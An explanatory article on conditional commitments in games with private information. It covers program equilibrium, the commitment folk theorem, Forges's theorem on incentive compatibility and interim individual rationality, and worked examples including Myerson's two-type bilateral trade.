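# Conditional commitment in games with private information: which outcomes can be sustained

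## What are conditional commitments, and what is a private type?

In game theory, a commitment is a binding choice that a player makes before play begins, such as a published price or an irreversible instruction to an agent. A conditional commitment is a binding rule that makes a player's action depend on the other players' commitments. A shop makes one when it promises to match any competitor's advertised price, as does a person who signs a contract that takes effect only if the other party signs too. In the 1950s, the economist Thomas Schelling described the strategic value of binding oneself. Software has since made conditional rules easier to write, because one program can read another before it acts.

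When all players know one another's payoffs, conditional commitments can sustain cooperation between people who would otherwise have no reason to cooperate. In most bargaining, however, each side knows something that the other does not. For example, a buyer knows what a house is worth to her, and a government knows the strength of its army. Game theorists call this private knowledge a player's *type*. It is harder to determine how much conditional commitments can achieve when players have private types. Stating that question exactly requires first understanding the simpler theory, in which players have no private information.

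### The Prisoner's Dilemma played by programs

Call the underlying game, in which players take actions and earn payoffs, the *base game*. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, used one in which two programmers each decide whether to open some private disk space to public use. Both prefer sharing by everyone to sharing by no one, but each does best by withholding while the other shares. This is the Prisoner's Dilemma, and the following payoffs fit it (player 1's payoff comes first in each cell):

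| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Player 1 earns more by defecting, whatever player 2 does. If player 2 cooperates, player 1 gets 5 by defecting instead of 3, and if player 2 defects, player 1 gets 1 instead of 0. The same is true for player 2, so both defect and earn 1 each, although each would have earned 3 if both had cooperated. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium of the base game, meaning the only pair of choices from which neither player gains by switching alone.

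Suppose each player submits a program instead of an action, and each program can read the other's text before it acts. Such a program is a *commitment device*, and the game of choosing devices is the *commitment game*. Tennenholtz proposed a short device that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. When both players submit this device, both programs cooperate and each player earns 3. If player 1 submits anything else, player 2's program defects and player 1 can earn at most 1. The same holds for player 2, so neither player has a reason to switch. Tennenholtz called such a pair of programs a *program equilibrium*. It works even if the players never meet again and care only about their own payoffs.

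The commitment game also has an equilibrium in which both players submit a program that always defects. Neither gains by switching programs, since the opponent defects regardless. To cooperate, the players have to settle on the same cooperative device. In *A commitment folk theorem*, Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010) think this is fairly likely if the players can talk beforehand.

### How one rule can depend on another

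Two rules that each depend on the other may not determine an outcome. Kalai and colleagues give the example of two retailers who each advertise a price of $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50. No pair of prices fits both promises. The same problem arises in the Prisoner's Dilemma if players condition on actions. If one player commits to match the other's action and the other commits to mismatch, no outcome is consistent with both rules. If both commit to match, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both consistent with the rules.

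One could penalise rules that fail to fit together. In *Conditional strategy equilibrium*, Bastianello and Ismail (2021) let players condition on actions, and everyone receives the worst payoff in the game whenever the rules do not single out an outcome. This gives sensible results for two players but is far too permissive for four or more. The players can then choose rules that fail to single out an outcome if any one player deviates, so every outcome of the base game becomes an equilibrium, however bad for some of them. Bastianello and Ismail respond by requiring that no group of players can gain by deviating together.

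Kalai and colleagues avoid the circle altogether. Their devices condition on *which device* the opponent has submitted, and not on the action that this device will produce. Formally, each device of player 1 comes with a response function, which assigns an action to every device that player 2 might submit, and player 2's devices work likewise. Both devices are in place before either responds. Each action then follows by looking up the other device in the list, so every pair of devices yields exactly one pair of actions. Tennenholtz's program fits this description, since it compares two texts and makes no attempt to predict what the other program will do. The retailers can also repair their advertisements in this way. If each promises to charge $50 less than the price *printed* in the other's advertisement, and both print $500, both sell at $450. (Michael Peters and Balázs Szentes later let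 contracts refer to one another by coding each contract as a number.)

### What commitments sustain when there are no secrets

In the Prisoner's Dilemma the threat that kept both players in line was mutual defection. Other games need a general measure of how severe a threat can be, and this is the *minmax* payoff: the lowest payoff to which the opponent can hold a player who replies to the punishment as well as she can. For player 1,

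v₁ = min over σ₂ of max over σ₁ of u₁(σ₁, σ₂),

where u₁ is her expected payoff and σ₁ and σ₂ are the two players' strategies, which may be random. In the table above, player 2 punishes hardest by defecting, player 1's best reply is to defect as well, and her minmax payoff is 1.

Sometimes the punisher has to randomise. In one of Kalai and colleagues' games, a trend-setter and a copier can each fight in style A or style B. When both fight, the trend-setter earns 3 if the styles differ and 1 if they match. If the copier always fought in style A, she could earn 3 by choosing B. If he chooses his style by tossing a coin, she expects 2 from either style, which is her minmax.

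The other half of the theorem concerns *feasible* payoffs, which are those that some joint plan of action, possibly randomised, would produce. Kalai and colleagues illustrate this with a game they call fight-or-relinquish. If one player fights and the other relinquishes, the fighter earns 10 and the other earns 0; if both fight, each earns 2; if both relinquish, each earns 0. Each player's minmax is 2. No single pair of actions gives both players more than 2, but tossing a coin to decide who fights gives each an expected payoff of 5, so (5, 5) is feasible.

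They proved that every finite two-player game has a set of commitment devices for which the equilibrium payoffs of the commitment game are exactly the feasible payoffs that give each player at least her minmax. In fight-or-relinquish, these payoffs fill the triangle with corners (2, 2), (2, 8) and (8, 2). Game theorists call this a *folk theorem*, after a well-known result with the same conclusion for games that players repeat indefinitely, though here a single round is enough. Tennenholtz had already proved a version limited to payoffs that the players can reach by randomising independently of each other. In fight-or-relinquish, that limit excludes equal payoffs above 3⅛, which the players get when each fights with probability ⅝, because players who randomise independently sometimes both fight and sometimes both relinquish.

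In the proof, the two devices jointly randomize the players' actions. Each device has three parts: the name of a joint plan, a number between 0 and 1, and a fallback action. If both devices name the same plan, they add their numbers, drop the whole part of the sum and use the remainder to draw a pair of actions from the plan. With the numbers 0.7 and 0.6, for instance, the remainder is 0.3, and under the coin-toss plan a remainder of up to 0.5 could mean that player 1 fights and player 2 relinquishes. If the devices name different plans, each plays its fallback action. In equilibrium, both players name the same plan, pick their numbers uniformly at random and draw their fallback actions from their minmax strategies. A player cannot change the odds by picking a different number, because every remainder remains equally likely. If she names another plan, she faces her opponent's minmax strategy,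 and she cannot adjust her action to the one it draws because no device in the set can react to the other's fallback action.

We still have to rule out equilibria that give a player less than her minmax. Kalai and colleagues do this by requiring commitment to be *voluntary*, which means that every player can also submit a neutral device. This device plays an action of her choice without conditions and hides that choice from the opponent's device. Their example is a divorcing couple in which each spouse may hire a lawyer or come alone. The other side's lawyer can see that a spouse has come alone, but not whether she will be cooperative or aggressive. Since the opponent's device can't respond to the action a player chooses through a neutral device, she faces one fixed strategy, perhaps a random one. Her best reply to any fixed strategy earns her at least her minmax by definition.

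The theorem extends to more than two players if the punishers can coordinate their punishment. The theorem also assumes that every player knows everyone's payoffs.

### Types, priors and a buyer with a secret

Games with private information were long difficult to analyze. If two firms are in a price war and neither knows the other's costs, what firm 1 should do depends on its beliefs about firm 2's costs, on its beliefs about firm 2's beliefs about firm 1's costs, and so on without end. Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, avoided this regress by supposing that a lottery determines each player's type before play. In his model, each player sees only her own type, but all of them know the odds of the lottery. A firm's type includes its costs, its financial resources, and how much it has learned about its rival.

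The result is a *Bayesian game*. It has a set of players, a set of possible types and a set of actions for each player, a probability distribution over combinations of types, and payoffs that depend on both types and actions. The distribution is called the *common prior* because all players start from it. This is a substantial assumption, since it excludes players who start with different beliefs about the probabilities. Harsanyi extended his theory to some of those cases, but *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2022) keeps the common prior.

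Suppose a seller owns a good he has no use for. It is worth either 10 or 4 to a buyer, with equal probability, and only she knows which. He asks for either 9 or 3, and at the same time she writes down the highest price she will accept, also 9 or 3. If her limit is at least his price, she buys at his price. The buyer has two types, one for each value, and her strategy has to specify a limit for each type. The seller has only one type because he has no private information.

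In a *Bayesian Nash equilibrium*, every type of every player does as well as it can on average, given the others' strategies and what the prior implies about their types. One such equilibrium has the seller asking 9, the buyer accepting 9 if her valuation is 10, and the buyer accepting no more than 3 if her valuation is 4. Asking 9 earns the seller 4.5 on average, since he sells half the time, while asking 3 would earn him a certain 3. The buyer who values the good at 10 gains 1 by paying 9. The buyer who values it at 4 would lose 5 by paying that, so she goes without. The prior does real work in this argument: if the valuation of 10 had a probability below one third, the seller would do better to ask 3. (There is another equilibrium, in which both types refuse to pay more than 3 and the seller asks 3.)

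One can judge the equilibrium at a price of 9 at three stages. *Ex ante*, before anyone learns a type, the buyer expects 0.5, the average of 1 and 0. At the *interim* stage, she knows her own valuation and expects 1 if it is 10 and 0 if it is 4. *Ex post*, when all types are known, a valuation of 4 means a missed sale, since at a price of 3 the seller would have earned 3 and the buyer 1. Holmstrom and Myerson (1983), in *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules with Incomplete Information*, distinguished six concepts of efficiency, partly by the stage at which one assesses the players' welfare. Whether the buyer favors a change can depend on the stage. If a change gives her 3 more when her valuation is 10 and 1 less when it is 4, she would accept it ex ante, because it is worth 1 to her on average, but she would refuse it if she already knew that her valuation was 4.

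### Where a secret enters the argument

In the complete-information theorem, the players agree on a joint plan and punish anyone who submits an unexpected device. Private information can disrupt both the plan and the punishment.

The plan may need to depend on a player's private type. Suppose the seller and the buyer agree that she will pay 9 if her valuation is 10 and 3 if it is 4. The good then always changes hands, and compared with the equilibrium above, the seller and the low-valuation buyer gain while the high-valuation buyer loses nothing. But a buyer who values the good at 10 can submit the device meant for a valuation of 4, pay 3, and gain 7 instead of 1. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, every deviation showed up as a mismatch between two texts. Here the seller's device cannot detect or punish the deviation, because the buyer has submitted exactly what a buyer with a valuation of 4 would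 submit. The plan is not *incentive compatible*, which would require that no type gains by passing for another.

Private information does less harm when the players want the same thing. Kalai and colleagues describe two people looking for a treasure that is equally likely to be in any of three places. Each lives at one of the places and knows whether the treasure is there, the third place is uninhabited, and digging requires both players. Without communication, they can meet at the treasure at most two-thirds of the time, but with devices they can always meet there. A player who has the treasure at home submits a "stubborn" device, which stays there. Otherwise, the player submits a "flexible" device, which goes to the opponent's home if the opponent's device is stubborn and to the third place if it is also flexible. Each player's choice of device reveals whether the treasure is at that player's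 home, and neither player has any reason to mislead the other.

The harshest punishment may also depend on the secret. Suppose a firm sells only in the north or only in the south, and a rival can start a price war in one region but not both. The firm earns 0 if the rival picks its region and 4 otherwise. A rival who knew the region could hold the firm to 0. If he doesn't know it and tosses a coin, each type of firm expects 2, and if he leans towards the north, the southern type gains exactly what the northern type loses. A payoff is *interim individually rational* if some single punishment, chosen without knowing the type, leaves every type no better off than the agreed plan does. Working out a minmax payoff for each type separately is not enough to test this. Forges (2013), in *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment*, proved that by committing at the interim stage, players can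 sustain exactly the feasible payoffs that are both incentive compatible and interim individually rational.

The difficulty does not arise when the harshest punishment is the same for every type. Forges and Salomon (2014), in *Bayesian Repeated Games and Reputation*, call such punishments *uniform* and note that they exist in a number of economic applications, including auctions and oligopoly. The buyer and seller game also has a uniform punishment, since a price of 9 is the worst the seller can do to the buyer at either valuation. But the punishers may have private information of their own that determines their best punishment. DiGiovanni and Clifton point out that in this case the punishment works in general only if the player who deviated has not learned the punishers' types.

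## Which outcomes can conditional commitments sustain when types are private?

When types are private, a joint plan has to prescribe actions for every possible combination of types. A player can undermine the plan by pretending to have a different type, or by refusing to take part and accepting the punishment. By Forges's theorem, players who commit at the interim stage can sustain exactly the feasible payoffs that are incentive compatible (no type gains by pretending to be another) and interim individually rational (no type gains by refusing to take part).

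The same limits apply to a *mechanism designer*, a trusted outsider who collects reports of the players' types and tells them which actions to take. *Definable and Contractible Contracts* (Peters and Szentes, 2009) defines the outcomes such a designer can implement as those that meet these two conditions. Under that definition, Forges's theorem means that players with suitable devices can sustain the same outcomes without the designer.

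### A game in which one player needs the other's secret

A small game from Peters and Szentes's paper shows what the two conditions require. Its players are called Row and Column. Row has one of two equally likely types, t1 and t2, and chooses a1 or a2. Column has no private information and chooses b1 or b2. Row's payoff comes first:

| | Column plays b1 | Column plays b2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Type t1 plays a1** | 3, 3 | −1, 4 |
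| **Type t1 plays a2** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Type t2 plays a1** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Type t2 plays a2** | −1, 4 | 3, 3 |

Each type of Row has one productive action, a1 for t1 and a2 for t2. If she takes the other action, neither player earns anything. If she takes the productive one and Column matches it (b1 with a1, b2 with a2), each earns 3. If he mismatches it, he earns 4 and she loses 1.

Without commitments, Row takes her productive action and Column has to guess her type. In the equilibrium that Peters and Szentes describe, he chooses each of his two actions with equal probability. He has no reason to favour either, because each matches one type and mismatches the other. Each type of Row expects a payoff of 1, the average of 3 and −1, and Column expects 3.5, the average of 3 and 4.

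Suppose the players would like to coordinate instead, on (a1, b1) when the type is t1 and on (a2, b2) when it is t2, so that both always earn 3. In the base game Column cannot match his action to Row's type, because he does not know it. Telling him would not help, because if he learned that the type was t1, he would play b2 and earn 4. Conditional commitments solve both problems. Row submits a different device for each type, and Column's device plays b1 against the t1 device and b2 against the t2 device. Column commits before he learns the type, so he cannot exploit the information Row's device reveals.

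Peters and Szentes write these devices as public contracts, each with a code number computed from its text. Row's contract for t1 commits her to a1 if Column's contract has the expected code and to a2 otherwise. Her contract for t2 reverses the two actions. Column's contract commits him to b1 or b2 depending on which of Row's two codes he sees, and leaves his choice open if her contract has any other code.

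Column earns 3 under this plan and 7/2 in the equilibrium without commitments, so the threat of returning to that equilibrium would not deter him from refusing. The 7/2 comes from Peters and Szentes' own table, though they also state the payoff as 3/2, which would make the threat sufficient. Row's contracts deter him by punishing refusal. If he submits the wrong contract, she takes her unproductive action, and he earns 0 whatever he does.

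### The truth-telling constraint

Write μ(t, s) for the plan, meaning the lottery over pairs of actions that the players intend to use when player 1 has type t and player 2 has type s. If player 1 has type t and the plan treats her as type t′, her expected payoff is

U₁(t′ | t) = Σₛ q(s | t) · u₁(μ(t′, s); t, s).

Here q(s | t) is the probability that she assigns to player 2's type s, given her own type. The claimed type t′ determines which actions the players take, while the true types t and s determine what those actions are worth to her. The payoff she expects from honesty is x₁(t) = U₁(t | t). A list of payoffs, one for each type of each player, is feasible if some plan μ produces all of them in this way. The plan is incentive compatible if

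x₁(t) ≥ U₁(t′ | t) for every pair of types t and t′,

and if the same holds for player 2. (With more than two players, s stands for the types of all the others.)

The coordinated plan passes this test. If Row has type t1 but reports t2, the players take (a2, b2) and she gets 0 instead of the 3 she would get by reporting truthfully. The same comparison holds for t2. Column has only one type, so he has nothing to misreport.

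The buyer and seller's plan sets a price of 9 or 3 depending on her valuation. It isn't incentive compatible, because a high-valuation buyer gains 7 by claiming the low valuation and only 1 by being honest. They can fix this by letting a buyer who claims the low valuation have the good at 3 only with probability p, with the seller keeping it otherwise. The false claim is then worth 7p, so the plan is incentive compatible if p is at most 1/7. At p = 1/7, the seller still earns slightly more than the 4.5 he would get without commitments, but when the valuation is 4, the good goes unsold six times out of seven.

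A designer who could only recommend actions would have to make each recommendation worth following once the player had heard it. For example, Column would disobey a recommendation to play b1 if he could infer from it that the type was t1. A commitment device removes this difficulty because it binds its owner's conduct.

But the player first has to choose a device, and any type can submit a device that another type can submit. A harsher threat from the seller would not solve the problem, because it would apply equally to the honest buyer with a valuation of 4. To treat the two buyers differently, the seller's device would need evidence of their valuations that they could not fake.

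### One punishment against every type

The other condition concerns a player who refuses the plan altogether. Let τ be a punishment strategy for player 2, which assigns a lottery τ(s) over his actions to each of his own types s. A payoff is interim individually rational for player 1 if there is a single τ such that

x₁(t) ≥ max over a₁ of Σₛ q(s | t) · u₁(a₁, τ(s); t, s) for every type t.

On the right-hand side, player 1 plays her best reply to the punishment, knowing her own type but not player 2's. Player 2's punishment τ can depend only on his own type, so the same τ has to work against all of player 1's types.

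A punishment can be much more severe when it depends on the punisher's own type, as the threat against Column shows. Row holds him to 0 by taking a2 if her type is t1 and a1 if it is t2. If she had to punish him without using her type, she would take a1 with the same probability α in either case. Column would then expect 2 − α/2 from b1 and 1.5 + α/2 from b2, so the lowest payoff she could hold him to would be 1.75, at α = 1/2.

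Column is in a weaker position when he has to punish Row. If he knew that her type was t1, he would play b2, and she could do no better than take a2 and earn 0. If he knew that it was t2, he would play b1 and again hold her to 0. Since he does not know, he plays b1 with one probability β against both types. Type t1 expects 3β − (1 − β) = 4β − 1 from her productive action, and she can always get 0 from the other. Type t2 expects 3(1 − β) − β = 3 − 4β from hers, or 0. What each type can secure therefore depends on β as follows:

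| Probability β of b1 | Type t1 secures max(4β − 1, 0) | Type t2 secures max(3 − 4β, 0) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| ¼ | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| ½ | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| ¾ | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

The sum is always at least 2, because 4β − 1 and 3 − 4β add up to 2 for any β, and replacing a negative number with 0 raises the total. Column can hold either type to 0, but the other type can then secure at least 2.

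Now suppose a plan gives each type of Row ½. When her type is t1, she takes a1, and Column plays b1 with probability 3/8 and b2 with probability 5/8. When her type is t2, she takes a2 and he reverses these probabilities. The plan is incentive compatible, since a type that imitated the other would take an unproductive action and earn 0. It also gives each type more than the 0 to which Column could hold her if he knew her type. Yet devices cannot sustain it, because whatever β Column threatens, at least one type can secure 1 or more by refusing. With a plan that gave t1 a payoff of 2 and t2 a payoff of 0, neither type would gain by refusing if Column threatened β = ¾. The least a plan can give one type therefore depends on how much it gives the other, even though Row has only one of the two types.

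The payoffs from any Bayesian Nash equilibrium of the base game satisfy both conditions. If a type could gain by imitating another, it could already gain in the base game by taking that type's action, which equilibrium rules out. The opponent's equilibrium strategy can serve as the punishment. A plan is therefore interim individually rational whenever it gives every type of every player at least what that type would earn in some equilibrium without commitments. The converse is false, since Column's payoff of 3 under the coordinated plan is interim individually rational even though he would earn 3.5 without commitments.

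### Devices that sustain every such plan

To prove that players can reach every payoff that meets the two conditions, one has to construct devices that achieve these payoffs. For two players, it is enough to add a claimed type to the device that Kalai and colleagues used when payoffs were known, which consisted of the name of a plan, a number between 0 and 1, and a fallback action. If both devices name the same plan, they combine their numbers as before to draw a pair of actions from the lottery that the plan prescribes for the two claimed types. If the devices name different plans, or one player has left the plan blank, each device plays its fallback action.

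In the proposed equilibrium for any plan μ that satisfies both conditions, each player names μ, reports her true type and picks her number uniformly at random. She draws her fallback action from the strategy that punishes her opponent, using her own type if that strategy depends on it.

When her type is t, player 1 cannot gain by submitting something else. As before, a different number does not change the odds, and a different fallback action has no effect while the two plans match. If she claims type t′, she expects U₁(t′ | t), which is at most x₁(t) because the plan is incentive compatible. If she names another plan or leaves it blank, she plays her fallback action against player 2's punishment τ(s) and expects at most the right-hand side of the second condition, which is no more than x₁(t). The same argument applies to player 2.

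In these devices, Row's claimed type affects Column's action only when both players have named the same plan. Her claim then selects the lottery from which the devices draw, so Column plays b1 against t1 and b2 against t2. If Column refuses the plan, Row's device still contains her claim, but no device in the set can make its fallback action depend on the other player's claim. Column therefore has to write down one action without knowing her type, as the second condition assumes. The proof depends on this restriction. Peters and Szentes's contracts sustain fewer outcomes in some games because a player who can write any contract might refuse the plan and still react to the type that his opponent's contract reveals.

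An outside source can also supply the randomness. DiGiovanni and Clifton, using Forges's notation, write a player's action as a response to the other players' devices and to a signal from a trustworthy randomising device. They add that in Forges's setting the randomising device may condition on the players' types. The truth-telling constraint keeps its force only if these are the types that players claim through their choice of devices. If the signal followed the true types regardless of what players submitted, the devices could carry out the seller's plan to charge 9 or 3 without relying on the buyer's honesty, and the theorem would no longer require incentive compatibility.

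Forges also proved that a single "universal, deterministic commitment game" has all of these payoffs among its equilibria. The four-part devices are universal in that the same set works for every plan, because the players can name any plan they like. Players therefore don't need a new kind of contract for each agreement, though they still have to settle on which plan to name. The devices are deterministic in that, once both are in place, they fix the two actions without any further lottery. All the randomness comes from the players' own choices of numbers and fallback actions.

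With three or more players, the devices that name the agreed plan can identify the one device that does not, and can combine their own numbers to draw a joint punishment. DiGiovanni and Clifton observe that the punishers may need to know one another's types to carry out the harshest joint punishment. In the four-part devices, the punishers' claims provide this information.

### Why no equilibrium escapes the two constraints

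The theorem's other half is that every equilibrium payoff satisfies both conditions. For any equilibrium of a commitment game, let μ(t, s) be the lottery over actions when the types are t and s. The equilibrium payoffs are feasible because μ produces them.

Incentive compatibility follows because each type can imitate any other. Suppose player 1 has type t but submits the device that type t′ would have submitted, or draws from the same lottery over devices if t′ randomises. Player 2's device faces what it would have faced from t′, so both devices act as they would have for t′. The resulting actions follow μ(t′, s), and player 1's expected payoff is U₁(t′ | t). In equilibrium this cannot exceed x₁(t), which is the first condition.

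The second condition is harder to prove because the opponent's device can respond differently to different deviations. When payoffs were known, the danger was that the device might react to the action the deviator chose. With private types, the deviation might also reveal the deviator's type. If Row's best deviation for t1 looked different from her best deviation for t2, Column's device could answer the first with b2 and the second with b1. This would hold both types to 0, and the plan that gives each of them ½ would become sustainable.

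Kalai and colleagues' neutral device prevents this. It hides a player's action from the opponent's device, and if every type can submit the same neutral device, it hides her type as well. The opponent's device then has a single response to it, τ(s), for each of the opponent's own types s. Each type of player 1 can submit the neutral device and choose her best action against τ, so her equilibrium payoff must be at least what that would give her. This is the inequality in the second condition, with the same τ for all of her types. Among the four-part devices, one with a blank plan works as the neutral device, because the opponent's fallback action does not depend on anything else the player has written.

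Peters and Szentes doubt that, when players have private information, an option not to participate is enough to show that the others gain nothing from tailoring their contracts to a deviation. In their model a deviator can write any contract that the language of arithmetic can express, including one that reacts to the others' contracts, so she may do better than by submitting a neutral one. They prove the result differently. For any set of contracts the others might write, there is one punishment that those contracts will impose whatever the deviator wants to commit to, provided she words her own contract the right way. The punishment may vary with the punishers' types, to the extent that their contracts do.

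The proof uses a contract that refers to itself. Suppose no such punishment existed. For every punishment, there would then be some commitment that the deviator could not combine with it. But she could write a contract that works out how the others' contracts will respond to its own code number, and then makes the very commitment that cannot go with that response. When she submits it, the others' contracts impose some punishment, and her contract makes the supposedly incompatible commitment. She has combined the two, which contradicts the assumption. (The others' contracts may still leave them a range of actions, and what they choose within that range can depend on how she deviated.)

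DiGiovanni and Clifton give a shorter proof of the corresponding claim for their own framework. They calculate the deviator's payoff as if the other players kept to their equilibrium actions. But a conditional device is meant to change those actions when someone deviates, so the calculation does not rule out tailored punishments. A neutral device would fill this gap in the proof.

### What Column loses by not knowing Row's type

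With both halves of the theorem in place, one can work out the most that Column could earn in any equilibrium of the commitment game. The plans that favour him most have Row always take her productive action while he mixes between matching and mismatching it. If he matches with probability λ, Row earns 4λ − 1 and he earns 4 − λ. In terms of her payoff x, his is (15 − x)/4. Averaging over her two types, whose payoffs are x₁ and x₂, gives him

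(30 − x₁ − x₂)/8.

Such a plan is incentive compatible as long as neither type of Row earns less than 0, because pretending to be the other type would lead her to an unproductive action. Column's payoff is therefore limited by how harshly he can punish Row. If he could hold each type to 0, he could sustain a plan that gave him 30/8 = 3.75. But x₁ and x₂ must add up to at least 2, so the most he can get is 28/8 = 3.5. He already earns 3.5 by guessing, so conditional commitments cannot raise his payoff in this game. Each type of Row can gain up to 2, because the coordinated plan gives her 3 instead of 1.

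Players can sometimes punish someone just as harshly without knowing her type. *Folk theorems for Bayesian (public good) games* extends the commitment theorem to games with uniform punishments, which are the harshest available against every type at once, and *independent private values*, which means that types are statistically independent and no player's payoff depends on another player's type. Public good games belong to this class. The others punish a player most by contributing nothing, however much she values a park or a clean river. In such games one can calculate each type's floor separately, since the same punishment enforces all of them.

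The seller's threat to ask 9 whatever the buyer's valuation limits her payoff to 1 if she values the good at 10 and to 0 if she values it at 4. Their original plan gives her 1 in either case and gives the seller 6 on average, twice what he could secure if she refused to pay more than 3. Everyone gets at least what they would get by refusing, and only the truth-telling constraint rules out the plan.

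## How much do hidden valuations cost two bargainers who can commit?

In the buyer and seller example, only the buyer's valuation was private. The truth-telling constraint ruled out one way of dividing the gains, but the players could still trade every time, for instance at a price of 3. When the seller's valuation is private too, there may be no sustainable plan under which every worthwhile trade takes place. The players then lose part of the gains, however they divide the rest.

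### Two traders with two possible valuations each

In his Nobel lecture, *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, Myerson (2007) works through a trade in which the seller and the buyer each have private information. Giving up the good costs the seller either 0 or 80, and the buyer values it at either 20 or 100. Each trader is equally likely to be either type, independently of the other. The seller with a cost of 0 and the buyer with a value of 100 are the *eager* types, and the other two are the *reluctant* types.

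To turn this into a commitment game, let the seller in the base game either deliver the good or keep it, and let the buyer pay any whole amount from 0 to 100. Without commitments, the buyer has no reason to pay, since paying does not affect delivery, and the seller has no reason to deliver. Commitment devices can make payment and delivery depend on each other. The seller punishes an unexpected device by keeping the good, and the buyer punishes one by paying nothing. Either punishment limits every type of the other trader to a payoff of 0, and no punishment can push the payoff lower, because a trader can always secure 0 by keeping the good or the money. A plan is therefore interim individually rational if every type expects at least 0 from it.

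The good should change hands unless both traders are reluctant. The following prices would divide the gains evenly when both are eager and give all the gains to the eager trader when only one is:

| | Buyer values the good at 100 | Buyer values the good at 20 |
|---|---|---|
| **Seller's cost is 0** | Trade at 50, joint gain 100 | Trade at 20, joint gain 20 |
| **Seller's cost is 80** | Trade at 80, joint gain 20 | No trade |

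The four cases are equally likely, so efficient trade is worth (100 + 20 + 20 + 0)/4 = 35 on average. If the traders knew each other's types, devices could sustain this plan in every case, because each price lies between the seller's cost and the buyer's value.

### Why the efficient plan fails

When types are private, the devices have to rely on what the traders claim. Suppose the seller is honest. An eager buyer who is also honest gains 50 if the seller is eager and 20 if he is reluctant, or 35 on average. If she claims to be reluctant, she pays an eager seller only 20 and gains 80. She gains nothing from a reluctant seller, because the devices then call off the trade, but her average is still 40. An eager seller likewise averages 35 by being honest and 40 by claiming a cost of 80, so the plan is not incentive compatible.

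If the traders used these prices anyway, some of them would lie. In one equilibrium, each eager trader poses as reluctant a fifth of the time. At that rate, an eager trader earns 32 on average whether honest or lying. Two eager traders fail to trade when both lie, and an eager and a reluctant trader fail to trade when the eager one lies, so the average joint gain falls from 35 to 32. Other prices can reduce the gain much more. Myerson considers splitting the difference in every case, with prices of 50, 10 and 90. In one equilibrium under those prices, eager traders lie 60% of the time, and the joint gain falls to 20.

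One might hope to find better prices, but no prices can make the efficient plan work. Under any efficient plan, a reluctant buyer gets the good half the time, namely when the seller is eager, and she must expect at least 0 or she would refuse. An eager buyer who poses as reluctant gets the good equally often and pays the same, but the good is worth 80 more to her. She therefore expects at least ½ × 80 = 40 from lying, and a plan that keeps her honest has to give her at least 40. The same reasoning gives an eager seller at least 40, because his cost is 80 lower than a reluctant seller's. Each trader is eager half the time, so on average the plan has to pay out

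½ × 40 + ½ × 40 = 40,

while efficient trade produces only 35. The argument leaves no room for cleverer devices, since it uses only the two conditions in Forges's theorem. It does assume that the traders already know their valuations when they commit and that they cannot prove them.

An outsider could close the gap by contributing 5 per meeting on average. For example, when both traders claim to be eager, the buyer could pay 40 and the seller receive 60, with the outsider adding the other 20. An eager buyer would then gain 60 from an eager seller and 20 from a reluctant one, for an average of 40, which is the same as she could get by lying. Two traders who have only their own commitment devices have nobody to supply this money.

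### The best plan they can sustain

The traders can make lying less attractive by trading less often when only one of them claims to be eager. Let q be the probability of trade in each of these two mixed cases, and keep the prices of 50, 20 and 80. A trader who claims to be reluctant now trades with probability q/2, so an eager trader can expect 40q from lying. Paying both eager types enough to keep them honest costs 40q on average. The joint gain is 25 from the meetings of two eager traders and 5q from each mixed case. The plan can therefore work only if

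40q ≤ 25 + 10q,

which means that q can be at most 5/6. At q = 5/6, the joint gain is 25 + 10 × 5/6 = 33⅓.

An eager buyer now expects ½ × 50 + ½ × 5/6 × 20 = 33⅓ if she is honest and ½ × 5/6 × 80 = 33⅓ if she lies, so she no longer gains from lying. The same figures hold for an eager seller. A reluctant trader expects 0 from honesty and would lose money by posing as eager. For example, a buyer who values the good at 20 would then pay 50 or 80 for it. Trading more often in one mixed case than in the other does not raise the total, because the joint gain depends only on the sum of the two trade probabilities, which can be at most 5/3.

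The four-part devices described earlier can carry out this plan. In a mixed case, they cancel the trade one time in six, although both traders know it is worth 20. These cancellations happen in one meeting out of twelve, and they must be final. If the traders could drop their commitments and trade after all, an eager trader who had posed as reluctant would get a second chance at the better price, and lying would again be profitable.

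The traders also have to commit without seeing each other's devices. Myerson notes that an eager seller who learned that the buyer had claimed to be eager would rather lie, because lying would give him a 5/6 chance of selling at 80, worth about 67, while telling the truth would give him 50. To keep him honest even then, the traders would have to reduce q from 5/6 to 5/8, and the joint gain would fall to 31¼.

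Reluctant traders get nothing from the plan with the largest joint gain. Other plans treat them better, but the total shrinks. If a reluctant buyer pays less than 20, and a reluctant seller receives correspondingly more than 80, posing as reluctant becomes more tempting, and the traders have to reduce q to offset this. Myerson calculates the following plans:

| Reluctant buyer pays | Reluctant seller receives | Probability of trade in mixed cases | Reluctant type expects | Eager type expects | Joint gain |
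|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 5/6 | 0 | 33⅓ | 33⅓ |
| 10 | 90 | 5/8 | 3⅛ | 28⅛ | 31¼ |
| 0 | 100 | 1/2 | 5 | 25 | 30 |

Commitment devices can sustain all three plans. No incentive-compatible plan is better than any of them for every type, so traders who know their own types will disagree about which to name. If they settle on the plan with the highest joint gain, the remaining loss is 1⅔.

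### When hidden valuations cost nothing

Suppose instead that the seller's cost is 0 or 60 and the buyer's value is 40 or 100. Two eager traders still gain 100 together, but a mixed pair now gains 40, so efficient trade is worth (100 + 40 + 40)/4 = 45 on average. An eager trader who poses as reluctant trades half the time and gains only 60 more per trade than a truly reluctant one, so she must expect at least 30 from being honest. Since each trader is eager half the time, the two together require 30 on average, well below the 45 available. Trade can be efficient and honest if the price is 50 when both are eager, 40 when only the seller is, and 60 when only the buyer is. An eager buyer then gains 45 on average by being honest and 30 by lying.

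If the reluctant seller's cost is d and the reluctant buyer's value is 100 − d, eager traders must receive d/2 on average to stay honest, and efficient trade produces 75 − d/2. Full efficiency is therefore sustainable as long as d is at most 75, which is the boundary between the two examples. Above 75, mixed pairs gain too little from trade to cover what eager traders must receive.

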